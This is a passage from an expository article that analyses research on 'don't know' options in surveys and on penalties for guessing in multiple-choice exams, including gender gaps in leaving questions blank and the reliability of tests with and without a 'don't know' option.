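| Tried to skip a question | 36.1% | 39.0% | 16.9% |
| Said they had answered some questions dishonestly | 20.7% | 24.3% | 13.0% |

The differences in quitting were not statistically significant. Décieux and colleagues then looked separately at the 80 students in the compulsory version who had tried to skip a question and received the error page. Of these, 35 percent quit, compared with 9 percent of a group that combined everyone in the free version with the compulsory-version students who never tried to skip. The researchers concluded that forcing answers makes people quit.

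That comparison is misleading because students were in the 35 percent group only if they had tried to skip a question. The percentages imply that about 29 students quit the compulsory version, 28 of whom had seen the error page. In the free version, about 30 quit and about 79 skipped something. If the same proportion of those who quit were skippers, about 37 percent of the skippers would have quit without seeing an error page. Unwillingness to answer personal questions could therefore explain both why students tried to skip and why they quit.

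The timing of the departures suggests that the error page mattered for some students. Among those who had seen it, many left at an open question about what they would change in their partner and at a question about sexually transmitted diseases, close to the end. But people who were free to skip could pass over these questions, so we can't infer from the pattern how many of the students who left would otherwise have finished.

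Estimates of the effect vary across studies. Stieger, Reips and Voracek (2007), in *Forced‐response in online surveys*, found that 64.1 percent of people quit when answers were compulsory and 18.6 percent when they were not, according to the figures Décieux and colleagues cite. The study, run on a University of Vienna server, was a quasi-experiment, so it isolates the effect less well than a fully randomised comparison would. Décieux and colleagues also cite experiments by Albaum, Roster and others that found no effect, but these used members of survey panels, who may be more tolerant because they earn points or other rewards for finishing. In a later experiment, Sischka, Décieux and colleagues (2020), in *The Impact of Forced Answering and Reactance on Answering Behavior*, found that compulsory answers increased both reactance and quitting and led people to write shorter answers to open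 questions. Compulsory answering probably drives some people away, at least when they are not working for a reward, but the gap between 35 and 9 percent is not a sound estimate of how many.

The figures on dishonesty are more useful because they compare randomly assigned groups. Students with a "prefer not to answer" option were the least likely to say they had answered dishonestly, even though they had to select a response to every question. The figures depend on students reporting their own dishonesty truthfully, and they exclude those who quit before reaching that question. They also concern reluctance to reveal an answer, which was not the main subject of Converse's or Krosnick's account.

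### Two ways to count support

Whether a "don't know" option appears to change public opinion depends on which respondents the percentages include. Elkjær and Wlezien found that average support for the majority positions on their eight issues was 67.3 percent of all respondents without the option and 58.8 percent with it. The majorities on the estate tax, a cut in capital gains tax and COVID vaccine mandates disappeared when the option was offered. Most people wanted to eliminate the estate tax when they couldn't choose "don't know", but it was the most common answer when they could.

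Nearly all of this drop occurs because people who say "don't know" still count in the total. Among people who gave an opinion, offering a "don't know" option moved the balance an average of only about one percentage point further from 50–50 across the eight issues. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about one time in eight (*p* = 0.12). The largest shift on a single issue was three points, on vaccine mandates.

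Both accounts predict that a "don't know" option will reduce the share of all respondents who support a policy, so the balance between support and opposition among people with an opinion is the better test of the two accounts.

The one-point shift seems to favour Krosnick, but even universal guessing would not have moved the average very far. If a share *q* of people would abstain when allowed to, and a majority *m* of the others support a policy, guessing by all of the would-be abstainers changes measured support by

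$$\text{shift} = q \times (m - 50\%)$$

In this experiment, *q* was about 15 percent and *m* about 69 percent, so guessing should have produced a shift of just under three points at most. The observed shift was about a third of that. The *p*-value implies a margin of error of roughly plus or minus 1.3 points, so the average shift is consistent with anything from no guessing to guessing by most of the would-be abstainers.

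Van de Maat also found that opinions hardly changed when she excluded people who gave no answer. In all four formats, most Dutch respondents opposed letting women freeze their eggs to have children later, and most supported surrogate motherhood. She concluded that the missing answers were probably much like the recorded ones. This is reasonable for questions with a clear majority and many abstentions, but less secure for questions such as whether to cut welfare benefits, on which opinion was almost evenly divided. Random guesses do not change a 50–50 split, so they cannot be detected in the answers to such a question.

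Van de Maat's data also provide some evidence against satisficing. If people use "don't know" to save time, a questionnaire that offers it should be quicker to complete. The average time was 181 seconds with forced choice, 186 with "don't know" in the list, and 196 when the question mentioned it too. Only the last format took significantly longer than the others, and its questions were longer. The option did not save much time overall, but these averages could hide a few people who quickly clicked "don't know" as a shortcut.

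### People who don't know may choose a mild answer

The calculations so far assume that someone without an opinion picks between two answers at random. When a question has more than two answers, people may instead choose an answer that commits them to little. Pew Research Center's experiments in the United States and Australia suggest that they often do.

Pew asked Americans how much confidence they had in India's prime minister, Narendra Modi. Without a "don't know" option, 34 percent said "some" and 42 percent said "not too much". Those shares were 14 and 17 points lower in the half of the sample that could say they had never heard of him. The shares who had "a lot" of confidence or none at all stayed about the same. In Australia, offering "not sure" reduced the share of "average" ratings from 47 to 33 percent for China's universities and from 40 to 27 percent for Chinese entertainment.

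Satisficing alone does not easily explain the Modi result. Some people with a view may have claimed not to know him to finish faster, but it seems unlikely that nearly a third of the sample did. Many of those who expressed mild confidence or mild doubt had probably never heard of him. Converse was right that these people had no opinion to report, but their answers were not spread evenly over the options.

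The balance still hardly moved. "Some" made up 45 percent of the two mild answers without the DK option and 44 percent with it. Most comparisons between countries also changed little. The largest exception was American confidence in Olaf Scholz, then Germany's chancellor, which differed by 11 points between the formats. But confidence in Scholz ranged from 16 percent in Argentina to 76 percent in the Netherlands, so the United States remained towards the lower end. Pew is now inclined to offer a DK option in its online international surveys. It did not run the experiment in every country it compares, though, and rankings could change more if people in some countries knew much less about a leader than people in others.

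### Who guesses, and on which issues

Population averages can hide guessing by a minority, so Elkjær and Wlezien asked respondents five factual questions about politics and grouped them by score. The least informed 18 percent got at most one right, and the best informed 36 percent got at least four.

When "don't know" was an option, 56 percent of the least informed respondents chose it on the estate tax, compared with 28 percent of the best informed. Without the option, the least informed split almost evenly between keeping and eliminating the tax. With the option, 39 percent of those in this group who gave an opinion wanted to keep the tax, a difference of about 10 points (*p* = 0.019). The views of the best informed barely changed.

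Converse's account predicts this, although the shift is larger than guessing alone would produce. If all of the 56 percent had guessed, support for keeping the tax would have been about 45 percent, not close to 50. Sampling error could easily account for the gap, since fewer than 200 of the least informed gave an opinion when they could say "don't know". Some of those who chose "don't know" may also have leaned towards keeping the tax without feeling sure enough to say so.

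The least informed also moved in the predicted direction on abortion (7.2 points), the infrastructure bill (5.6) and transgender military service (5.0), though the last shift was not statistically significant. The shift on the minimum wage was smaller and could have been due to chance. There was no shift in the predicted direction on capital gains tax, border security or vaccine mandates. With eight issues tested, a few apparent effects may be due to chance, and none of these would remain significant under a strict correction for the number of tests. The stronger evidence is the overall pattern, in which the least informed moved most on several issues and the best informed hardly moved on any.

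Leaving out the "don't know" option also changed how the least and best informed respondents compared. It reversed which group appeared more supportive on abortion and the infrastructure bill, widened the gap between them on transgender military service, and narrowed it on the estate tax. Studies of political inequality often compare the opinions of rich and poor people to see whose preferences the government follows. Elkjær and Wlezien warn that some of the differences in these studies may come from guessing, because poorer people tend to have less political information and most of the surveys did not offer "don't know". They found weaker effects between income groups than between information groups, so the warning applies mainly to obscure issues.

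People who gave an opinion were also more confident when the DK option was offered, by an average of 0.07 standard deviations on the minimum wage and 0.6 on the estate tax. Elkjær and Wlezien count this in favour of their view that many abstainers lack an opinion. The difference shows that unsure people were more likely to abstain, as they would if they had a confidence threshold. But an unsure person may still have a weak opinion, and unsure people should be the most tempted to satisfice, since they have the most work to do to reach an answer. Most people were confident in either case. On average, 91 percent of those who gave an opinion said they were fairly or extremely sure of it.

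Elkjær and Wlezien estimated that 37 percent of people who would have answered "don't know" guessed when they didn't have that option. The estimate was 73 percent among the least informed and 4 percent among the best informed. The least informed also choose "don't know" more often, so random guesses would make up about 16 percent of all their answers, compared with less than half a percent for the best informed.

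These estimates assume that everyone who didn't guess had a real preference, and that these preferences matched, on average, those of people who answered when "don't know" was available. They therefore ignore people who had no settled view but relied on a general cue. The overall figure also depends on the shift in the average, which is small and uncertain, but it is not far from the upper limit of about a quarter implied by Krosnick and colleagues' consistency test, which used different people, questions and methods. Both studies are consistent with a sizeable minority of would-be abstainers guessing, but neither supports the claim that nearly all do.

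Some people may choose "don't know" to avoid effort and others because they have no opinion to give. If the option is removed, a well-informed person who would have chosen it on the minimum wage can probably give a meaningful answer, but someone who has never heard of the estate tax probably cannot. The same person may also avoid effort on a familiar issue and admit ignorance on an obscure one. *How Explicit "I Don't Know" Options Affect Survey Responses*, Ghassim's report of a ten-country experiment, found that more people chose "don't know" as questions became more demanding. It concluded that offering the option encouraged some satisficing but became more useful on harder questions.

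A "don't know" option can also bias the results when people want to hide their views. Elkjær and Wlezien cite Adam Berinsky's work on racial integration, which found that the option let people avoid giving socially unacceptable answers. The remaining answers made the public look more favourable to integration than it was, though forced answers might have done the same.

Elkjær and Wlezien advise leaving out the "don't know" option on prominent issues, where it mostly wastes answers, and considering it on obscure ones, especially when comparing groups. Including it on prominent issues reduces precision only slightly, however. About 6 percent of their respondents abstained on the minimum wage, which makes the margin of error only about 3 percent wider. On the estate tax, the loss of 38.5 percent makes it about 28 percent wider. For the least informed group, the standard error rises from about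 2.4 to 3.5 points. That increase is worth accepting if the option removes a 10-point error caused by guessing, but not if the people who chose "don't know" had weak but genuine reasons for wanting to keep the tax.

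## Tests with penalties: who guesses and who leaves a blank

An examiner, unlike a pollster, can mark answers and penalize the wrong ones. Many multiple-choice tests take off part of a point for a wrong answer but nothing for a blank, as the SAT used to do. The penalty discourages guessing, but it also means that two people with the same knowledge can get different scores if one guesses when unsure and the other leaves a blank.

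### What a guess is worth

The usual penalty comes from *formula scoring*. On a question with *k* options, a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses 1/(*k* − 1) of a point, and a blank scores zero. Someone whose answer has a chance *p* of being right can therefore expect to gain

$$p - \frac{1-p}{k-1} = \frac{kp-1}{k-1}$$

A blind guess among *k* options is right with probability 1/*k*, and the penalty makes its expected value zero. With any better chance, a student gains on average by answering. On a question with four options, a wrong answer loses a third of a point. A student who rules out one option and guesses among the other three has an expected gain of 1/3 − 2/9 = 1/9 of a point. After ruling out two options, the expected gain is 1/3 of a point.

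Suppose two students each know 60 of 100 four-option questions and have no idea about the rest. Under formula scoring, which here deducts a third of a point for each wrong answer, a student who leaves the other 40 blank scores 60. A student who guesses gets about 10 right and 30 wrong, loses 10 points for the wrong answers, and also scores about 60. Under number-right scoring, which counts only correct answers, the guesser would score about 70. If both could rule out one option on each of those 40 questions, the guesser would score about 4.4 points more than the other student under formula scoring.

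Budescu and Bar-Hillel (1993), in *To Guess or Not to Guess*, argue that a test taker who wants the highest expected score never gains by leaving a blank. The chances of the *k* options being right add up to one, so the most likely option has at least a 1/*k* chance, which is enough for answering to break even. Koriat and Goldsmith's students in Haifa had reason to withhold their doubtful answers only because their penalties were much heavier.

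Instructions for tests with formula scoring typically discourage guessing. This misleads anyone who wants a high score, and students who obey are at a disadvantage to those who don't. Better instructions are hard to write. Budescu and Bar-Hillel think even advising people to answer when they have partial knowledge is problematic, though generally beneficial, because people misjudge their own uncertainty and may have goals other than the highest expected score. A deceptive question can also lead a student to rule out the right answer, as someone convinced that Sydney is Australia's capital would rule out Canberra. Budescu and Bar-Hillel endorse number-right scoring, which gives everyone a reason to answer every question. The main argument for a penalty is that number-right scoring rewards more lucky guesses, which add random error to the scores.

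### Turning down a favourable bet

In *Shut Up And Guess*, the blogger Scott Alexander describes a set of exams with 150 true-or-false questions each. A right answer earned one point, a wrong one lost half a point, and "don't know" scored zero, so a random guess gained a quarter of a point on average. Alexander explained this to about five classmates who had been answering "don't know". One had done so 30 times and could have expected 7.5 more points by guessing. All of them answered "don't know" just as often on the next exam.

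Some of the classmates suspected a flaw in the calculation. Others expected to get more than half of their guesses wrong, although anyone who believed that could pick the opposite answer. Another accepted the calculation but said that a test should measure knowledge and not luck. He later guessed freely on an exam with eight options per question and no penalty.

Alexander blames loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. Someone who minds losses twice as much would be indifferent to a blind guess on these exams, because losing half a point would feel as bad as gaining one point feels good, and both are equally likely. Anyone more loss-averse would not guess. On a four-option test with formula scoring, someone who minds losses twice as much would answer only when at least 40 percent sure, whereas someone maximising their expected score needs to be only 25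 percent sure. The loss-averse person would therefore leave a blank after ruling out one option but answer after ruling out two. On 36 questions with one option ruled out, they would score four points less on average than if they had guessed.

Leaving a question blank can still be sensible for someone who cares about something other than their expected score. Thirty blind guesses on Alexander's exams had about a 2 percent chance of lowering the total, and a student who was sure of being just above the pass mark might reasonably avoid even that risk.

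### Equal knowledge, different scores

Researchers need to measure knowledge separately to find out whether willingness to guess affects scores. Much of the evidence comes from comparing men and women, because many experiments have found that women are, on average, more risk-averse than men.

In *Gender Differences in Willingness to Guess*, Baldiga (2012) gave 406 people at a Harvard laboratory 20 history questions from SAT practice tests, each with four options. Some participants lost a quarter of a point for a wrong answer and others lost nothing. The quarter-point penalty is lighter than formula scoring would set for four options, so even a blind guess under it gained 1/16 of a point on average. Participants also accepted or declined 20 gambles with the same payoffs and known odds. Finally, they had to answer all 20 history questions and state their confidence, under a payment rule that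 rewarded honest statements.

Without a penalty, all but one person answered every question. With the penalty, men left an average of 1.6 questions blank and women 2.8. When everyone had to answer every question, women got slightly fewer right than men (11.9 against 12.7). But even compared with men who scored the same on that forced test, women left more blanks under the penalty. Women were about as confident in their answers as men.

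Women declined more of the gambles. When Baldiga adjusted for both the gambles and confidence, the gap between women's and men's chances of skipping a question fell from 6.0 to 3.9 percentage points. The remaining gap may be because women are more bothered by giving a wrong answer and men by missing a right one. Measurement error could also explain some of it. About a quarter of the participants in the penalty groups made inconsistent choices among the gambles, and adjusting for a noisy measure of risk attitudes removes too little of their effect.

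Baldiga estimated that each skipped question lowered scores by nearly a quarter of a point, about four times what a blind guess would add on average. Under this rule, an answer with a 40 percent chance of being right is worth that much, so people were evidently skipping questions they partly knew. Ackerman's participants did the same on the word analogies. Women scored nearly half a point, or about a tenth of a standard deviation, lower than men who had done equally well on the forced test.

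Coffman and Klinowski (2020), in *The impact of penalties for wrong answers on the gender gap*, studied the effects of Chile's removal of the penalty from its national college entrance exam. The change reduced a large gender gap in skipped questions. It also narrowed gender gaps in mathematics, social science and chemistry scores, mainly among high performers. The stakes were far higher than in a laboratory, but everyone faced the new rule at the same time, so the comparison is less reliable than a randomised one.

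A test can also discourage guessing by rewarding blanks. Iriberri and Rey-Biel (2019), in *Brave Boys and Play-It-Safe Girls*, arranged this for a mathematics contest in Madrid and analysed 9,906 tests by students aged 10 to 17. Each question had five options, and a right answer earned five points and a wrong one nothing. A blank earned nothing on the first 13 questions and one point on the last 12. Subtracting one point from each possible mark on the last 12 questions and then dividing by four gives ordinary formula scoring, so a score maximiser would again never gain by leaving a blank.

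On the last 12 questions, boys left an average of 4.5 blank and girls 5.4. Girls had also left more blanks on the first 13, where a blank could not help them, but once blanks earned a point, the gap in blanks widened by 0.14 standard deviations and the gap in scores by 0.05. In rankings of about 1,000 students, girls were on average about 51 places behind boys when blanks earned nothing, and the reward put them about ten places further back, so most of the difference in results had some other cause.

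The reward always applied to the later questions, so the gap in blanks might have widened because girls tired sooner. Iriberri and Rey-Biel checked the three previous contests, in which the rule had stayed the same throughout, and found no sign of this. They also found that the reward widened the gap mainly among students who had done well on the first part. This makes sense if stronger students more often have partial knowledge, since leaving a blank lowers a student's expected score only when it replaces an informed guess.

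Iriberri and Rey-Biel attribute most of the gap in blanks to risk aversion, but their measure of risk aversion is weak. They asked students how sure they had needed to be before answering the questions on which a blank earned a point. This mostly measures the behaviour that risk aversion is supposed to explain.

### When penalties do little harm

Funk and Perrone (2016), in *Gender Differences in Academic Performance*, reached a different conclusion in a field experiment with more than 500 students at a large Spanish university. The students' microeconomics final had one part with penalties and one without, and the researchers randomly varied which questions carried penalties. Women did better than men on both parts, and their lead was larger on the part with penalties. Risk aversion affected how students answered but not their overall scores. High-ability students did relatively better under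 penalties, and more of these students were women.

Arithmetic may explain part of this result. Suppose one student knows 80 of 100 four-option questions, another knows 60, and both guess the rest. On average, they would score 85 and 70 under number-right scoring, but 80 and 60 under formula scoring. The penalty widens the gap from 15 to 20 points, so a group that knows more can move further ahead even if it loses a few points by leaving blanks.

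In a similar course in Finland, however, penalties did lower women's scores. In *Gender differences in multiple-choice questions and the risk of losing points*, Riukula compared women and men with the same results on the first of two exams. On the second, women left more multiple-choice items blank and lost points as a result, but did no worse than men on the open-ended questions.

Evidence from Turkey's university entrance exam, which has five options per question and a quarter-point penalty for each wrong answer, is also mixed. In *Hit or Miss*, Akyol, Key and Krishna (2022) built a statistical model of how candidates decide whether to answer. They estimated that women and high-ability candidates were more averse to risk, but that this had only a small effect on scores. They see the small effect as a reason to keep penalties.

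Atwater and Saygin (2020), in *Gender Differences in Willingness to Guess on High-Stakes Standardized Tests*, found that the gender gap in blanks depends on the subject. They analysed the first-time exam takers in a random sample of 10,000 applicants from 2008. Turkish students choose a track in high school that determines how much each section of the exam counts. Women left more blanks than men in the quantitative track, especially in mathematics and on harder questions, but there was no significant difference in the other tracks. In the published version, *Gender differences in leaving questions blank on high-stakes standardized tests* (2021), they report that in literature, men in the quantitative track left more blanks than women.

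Risk aversion alone does not explain this pattern, and confidence in particular subjects fits it better. For students in the quantitative track, science counted for much more than social science, so a general dislike of risk should have produced a wider gap in science, but the gaps were about the same. Among candidates with equal results, men were more likely to call themselves good at mathematics, science and social science, while women were more likely to call themselves good at literature. Controlling for these self-ratings made the gaps smaller.

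Without a forced test like Baldiga's, Atwater and Saygin measured unwillingness to guess as the number of blanks divided by the total of blanks and wrong answers. This ratio can make a more skilled student look more cautious. Suppose two students each leave five blanks and guess on ten questions. If one gets seven guesses wrong, the ratio is 5/12, or 42 percent. If the other gets four wrong, it is 5/9, or 56 percent, although both were equally willing to guess.

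Most of these studies find that women leave more blanks than men in at least some settings, and they differ mainly on how much the blanks lower women's scores. Baldiga's estimate is a tenth of a standard deviation and the Madrid estimate is a twentieth, and an experiment with 500 students could easily miss effects of that size. Small effects can still matter to individuals when admission depends on rank. Near the 95th percentile of the Turkish exam, one point moved a candidate by 1,689 places.

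### Blanks on a test without penalties

Some students leave questions blank even when there is no penalty for a wrong answer. In Madrid, about a fifth of boys and a quarter of girls left at least one question blank when blanks and wrong answers both scored zero.

*Bridging the Gender Gap in Exam Performance through Nudges and Stress Reframing* (Franco and Gomez-Ruiz, 2024) evaluated an attempt to change this in Uruguay. The 4,658 participants were applying to a free coding programme whose 64-question entrance exam had no penalties. Some received a version that reminded them that wrong answers would not lose them points and encouraged them to complete as many questions as they could. Others received the same message with a text that presented stress as a sign of readiness, and later a 30-second relaxation exercise.

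The message alone raised women's scores by 0.08 standard deviations, and the combined version raised them by 0.18. Neither affected men, who were already answering most questions. The combined version raised the share of the exam that women completed by 5.5 percentage points, from 83 percent. It also increased the number of women admitted by 9 percent, whereas the message alone had no effect on the gender gap in admissions.

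Women's accuracy on the questions they attempted stayed the same or rose slightly. If the extra answers had all been blind guesses, accuracy should have fallen, so many of them probably came from partial knowledge or more effort. Lack of time probably doesn't explain the original blanks, since applicants had three hours and took less than 110 minutes on average.

The larger effect is less certain than the smaller one because only one version of the exam included the stress exercise, and that version might have been easier. Franco and Gomez-Ruiz compared results on the same versions in two earlier years and found no sign that it was easier. They cannot tell whether women benefited from the text about stress, the pause or a friendlier exam.

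### Credit for partial knowledge

Students who have narrowed a question down to two options must normally guess or leave a blank, but a test could let them report their doubt instead. In *Gender, confidence, and the mismeasure of intelligence, competitiveness, and literacy*, Harrison, Ross and Swarthout (2026) paid people to report truthfully how sure they were, as proper scoring rules do in forecasting. Petrova (2026), in *Women score higher than men on fluid intelligence tests*, explains that when participants could spread their answer over several options, women scored higher than men. The result is striking enough to need replication, as the economics blog Marginal Revolution noted in *It would take more than one paper to establish these claims* (2025).

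*Elimination testing* is simpler, because students only cross out the options they believe are wrong. Vanderoost, Janssen and colleagues (2018), in *Elimination testing with adapted scoring reduces guessing and anxiety in multiple-choice assessments*, tried a version in which a student who crosses out *x* wrong options out of *n* receives

$$\text{score}(x) = \frac{x}{(n-x)(n-1)}$$

Anyone who crosses out the right answer loses 1/(*n* − 1) of a point, the same as for a wrong answer under formula scoring. A student who guessed among the remaining *n* − *x* options would be right with probability 1/(*n* − *x*), so the expected gain from answering equals the score above. Elimination testing therefore gives students for certain the score they would earn on average by guessing. With four options and one crossed out, that is again 1/9 of a point.

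The table gives the scores for questions with five options. It also includes an older form of elimination testing, which adds a quarter of a point for each wrong option crossed out and subtracts a full point for crossing out the right answer.

| Wrong options ruled out | Blank under formula scoring | Average from guessing under formula scoring | Elimination, adapted scoring | Elimination, older scoring |
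|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1/16 | 1/16 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 0 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 0 | 3/8 | 3/8 | 3/4 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Under the adapted scoring, students can still do better on average by choosing a single option. If a student is down to two options and thinks one of them is 60 percent likely to be right, choosing it alone earns 0.6 − 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.5 points on average, while keeping both earns 0.375. By keeping both, the student gives up an eighth of a point on average, compared with half a point for leaving a blank under formula scoring.

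Vanderoost and colleagues compared elimination testing with formula scoring in the final exams of 683 medical students in Leuven, Belgium. First-year master's students took paediatrics with elimination testing and gynaecology with formula scoring, and second-year students did the reverse. More than 95 percent of students used elimination testing to express doubt on at least one question. The share of questions left blank was about five percentage points lower under elimination testing than under formula scoring.

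In gynaecology, women left more blanks than men under formula scoring (8.4 against 6.6 out of 80 on the first exam date) but slightly fewer under elimination testing (2.6 against 2.8). In paediatrics there was no such gap under formula scoring. The scoring method had no detectable effect on average scores or on the difference between men's and women's scores, so there is little evidence that fewer blanks changed who did well. In both courses, the two methods were used with students from different years. The overall fall in blanks is still convincing because it occurred in both courses, but the evidence on the gender gap comes from only one.

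*Negatively-Marked MCQ Assessments That Reward Partial Knowledge Do Not Introduce Gender Bias* (Bond et al., 2013) found no gender difference in scores on a voluntary practice test that used the older scoring. Average scores rose, as expected from the table, so an examiner who adopted that method would have to write harder questions or raise the pass mark.

The Leuven students who answered a follow-up survey said elimination testing took more time, and on average they did not clearly prefer either method. Some students and teachers objected to giving a future doctor partial credit for an answer that failed to rule out a dangerous option. The adapted scoring limits this problem, because an answer that leaves any doubt earns less than half a point and nobody can pass the test with such answers alone.

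## Whether a "don't know" option makes knowledge tests measure better

Students who leave a question blank often have some idea of the answer, so a test that allows blanks misses part of what they know. Many examiners accept this loss because they expect fewer of the remaining answers to be lucky guesses. Whether they are right depends on the test's reliability and validity.

A test is reliable if students would rank in much the same order on another test of the same kind. Researchers usually estimate this from a single sitting with Cronbach's alpha, which is close to 1 when students who do well on some questions also do well on the others, and close to 0 when their results on different questions are unrelated. A knowledge test is valid if its scores reflect knowledge and nothing else.

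### Luck and caution

Guessing lowers reliability. Suppose a class takes a test with 100 true-or-false questions. The average student knows 40 answers, the standard deviation between students is 10, and everyone guesses the rest. Someone who knows ten more answers than a classmate will score only five points more on average, because the classmate guesses half of those ten correctly. Differences in knowledge therefore produce a variance of 5² = 25 in the scores, and luck on about 60 guesses adds a variance of 60 × ¼ = 15. Reliability is the share of the total variance that comes from lasting differences between students:

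$$\text{reliability} = \frac{25}{25+15} \approx 0.63$$

If the average student knew 80 answers and guessed the other 20, reliability would rise to 25/30, or about 0.83. Guessing therefore lowers reliability most on tests that are far too hard for the people taking them.

A DK option removes this error if students use it instead of guessing blindly. But some students use it even when they have partial knowledge, and cautious students do so more than bold ones. A cautious student tends to be cautious throughout the test, so differences in caution can raise Cronbach's alpha just as differences in knowledge do. A DK option can therefore raise reliability partly by measuring caution rather than knowledge.

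For example, if knowledge accounted for 60 percent of the variance in scores, caution for 15 percent and luck for 25 percent, reliability would be 0.75. If knowledge accounted for 65 percent of the variance on a forced-answer test and luck for 35 percent, reliability would be only 0.65, but the test would measure knowledge better.

### Asking medical students for their best guess

Muijtjens, van Mameren and colleagues (1999), in *The effect of a 'don't know' option on test scores*, measured both effects in true-or-false exams at Maastricht University. Medical students finishing a second-year or third-year course first answered "true", "false" or "don't know". They then had to replace every "don't know" with "true" or "false". About 54.5 percent of the replacement answers were right in one course and 55.9 percent in the other, compared with the 50 percent expected from random guessing.

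The students therefore knew slightly more than they had claimed. If they guessed blindly whenever they didn't know the answer, they would have to know about 9 and 12 percent of these answers in the two courses to be right this often. That share is also the expected gain from answering under formula scoring.

Replacing the "don't know" answers with forced answers raised the average score, counted as right minus wrong answers, by 2.5 percentage points in one course and 3.4 in the other. The standard deviation between students was 11 points. Students would have gained roughly in proportion to how often they had chosen "don't know", if their guesses were equally good. But reliability was lower with forced answers. The difference shrank when Muijtjens and colleagues kept only questions close to the core of the course, where students probably had less need to guess.

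Guessing should be a bigger problem on *progress tests*, which medical schools use to follow students' knowledge over several years. *The progress test of medicine* (Tio, Schutte and colleagues, 2016) describes the Dutch version, which more than 10,000 students took four times a year. Students in every year answered the same 200 questions, set at the level of a graduating doctor, so first-year students could not know most of the answers. The schools offered a question mark as a DK option, partly to teach future doctors that they cannot know everything.

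In *The don't know option in progress testing*, Ravesloot, Van der Schaaf and colleagues (2015) studied a similar test for Dutch radiology residents (doctors training as specialists). They split 200 true-or-false questions into two halves. All 337 residents took one half with a DK option and then the other without it, and were randomly assigned which half came with the option. Among residents in the same year of training, average reliability was 0.74 with the option and 0.62 without it.

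An examiner can make up for low reliability by adding questions. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the factor by which a test must grow to raise its reliability from 0.62 to 0.74:

$$\frac{0.74 \times (1-0.62)}{0.62 \times (1-0.74)} \approx 1.74$$

The forced version would need about 74 more questions for every 100 to be as reliable as the version with a "don't know" option. The result varied between groups, but reliability was higher with the option in nine of ten comparisons, and the forced version would have needed between 33 and 230 extra questions to match it. Everyone took the forced version second, so tiredness or the unfamiliar format may have contributed to its lower reliability.

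### How much of the score was caution?

Ravesloot and colleagues also tested whether the DK option made scores less valid. They used each resident's score on the forced half to measure knowledge. After accounting for length of training, this measure explained another 27 percent of the variance in scores on the half with the DK option. How often residents chose "don't know" explained a further 8 percent, which the researchers attributed largely to differences in willingness to take risks. Women chose "don't know" slightly more often than men with similar knowledge, but they did not score significantly lower.

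The 8 percent figure probably overstates the effect of caution, because the forced half, with a reliability of 0.62, measures a resident's knowledge only roughly. If two residents have the same forced score but one chooses "don't know" more often, that resident may know less rather than be more cautious.

The average scores support this explanation. On one half of the test, residents with the DK option answered about 52.6 percent of the questions correctly and chose "don't know" on 26.4 percent. Residents who had to answer the same questions got 65.4 percent right. The difference of 12.8 points is slightly less than half of 26.4, so the withheld answers would have been right about 49 percent of the time. The same calculation gives 51 percent for the other half. The average resident therefore lost almost nothing by choosing "don't know", because the withheld answers were about as accurate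 as coin tosses.

These estimates could easily be wrong by several points, so the residents may have had as much hidden knowledge as the Maastricht students. Tiredness may also have lowered the forced scores. And an average can hide differences between residents, since Ravesloot and colleagues found that frequent use of the option lowered scores more among those who knew more. Still, the averages give little reason to think the option concealed much knowledge.

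### A crossover with the opposite result

*Comparison of formula and number-right scoring in undergraduate medical training* (Cecilio-Fernandes, Medema and colleagues, 2017) found that forced answers were more reliable. In the study, 298 students from four Dutch medical schools took two 100-question tests. One group had a "don't know" option only on the first test, and the other group only on the second.

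The researchers analysed the results with the *Rasch model*, which places students' ability and questions' difficulty on one scale. For a question with only right and wrong answers, a student with ability θ ("theta") has the following chance of answering a question of difficulty *b* correctly:

$$P(\text{right}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-b)}}$$

The table compares their estimates with those from the two earlier experiments.

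| Experiment | Reliability with DK option | Reliability with forced answers |
|---|---|---|
| Muijtjens and colleagues, second-year course | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Muijtjens and colleagues, third-year course | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Ravesloot and colleagues, average | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| Cecilio-Fernandes and colleagues, first test | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Cecilio-Fernandes and colleagues, second test | 0.77 | 0.82 |

Part of the disagreement may come from the choice of students and questions. Cecilio-Fernandes and colleagues left out first-year students and questions that very few students could answer, so there was less blind guessing for the "don't know" option to prevent. Many of their questions also had more than two options, which makes lucky guesses rarer than on a true-or-false test.

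The scoring also differed, because the Rasch analysis of the version with a DK option ranked "don't know" below a right answer and above a wrong one. Students' abilities often did not follow that order. The researchers found 36 questions that did not work as expected with the option, compared with 12 without it. On 25 of the 36, students who answered wrongly were more able, on average, than those who chose "don't know".

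Cecilio-Fernandes and colleagues removed these questions before they calculated reliability, but a milder form of the same problem may have remained in the others. The problem also affects ordinary formula scoring, because a student who rules out two options and then picks the wrong one loses points, while a student who knows nothing can leave the question blank and lose none.

### When Dutch medical schools dropped the question mark

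In 2022, Dutch medical schools replaced their progress test with one that had no question mark ("don't know") option. Van Wijk, Donkers and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of the Question Mark Option in Progress Testing*, used the change to look for knowledge that the old test had missed. The old test used formula scoring and had 200 questions, each with two to four options and a question mark. The new test was adaptive, meaning a computer chose each question based on the student's previous answers. It had 120 scored questions and estimated each student's ability, θ, from the difficulty of the questions they got right and wrong.

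The study included 5,914 students at seven schools who had taken at least two old tests and three new ones between September 2021 and May 2023. Van Wijk and colleagues expressed every result as a number of standard deviations above or below the average for students at the same stage. They then predicted each student's result on the new test from their old score and their use of the question mark:

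$$\text{new score} = a + b \times \text{old score} + c \times \text{question marks}$$

The coefficient *c* was positive in every year.

| Year of study | Students | Correlation between old and new scores | Coefficient for question marks (*c*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,067 | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 1,017 | 0.71 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 415 | 0.70 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 2,615 | 0.79 | 0.24 |
| 5 | 800 | 0.80 | 0.22 |

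If two first-year students had equal old scores but one had used the question mark one standard deviation more, that student would score about 0.47 standard deviations higher on the new test, on average.

Partial knowledge explains this, not blind guessing, because the old test's penalty cancelled the average gain from guessing blindly. Suppose the old test had 200 four-option questions. One student knows 60 answers and can rule out one option on another 90 questions, but answers only the 60 and scores 60. A second student knows only 50 answers and can also rule out one option on another 90. By guessing on those 90, the second student gains ten points on average and also scores 60. The first student knows more, but scores higher on average only when both have to answer every question.

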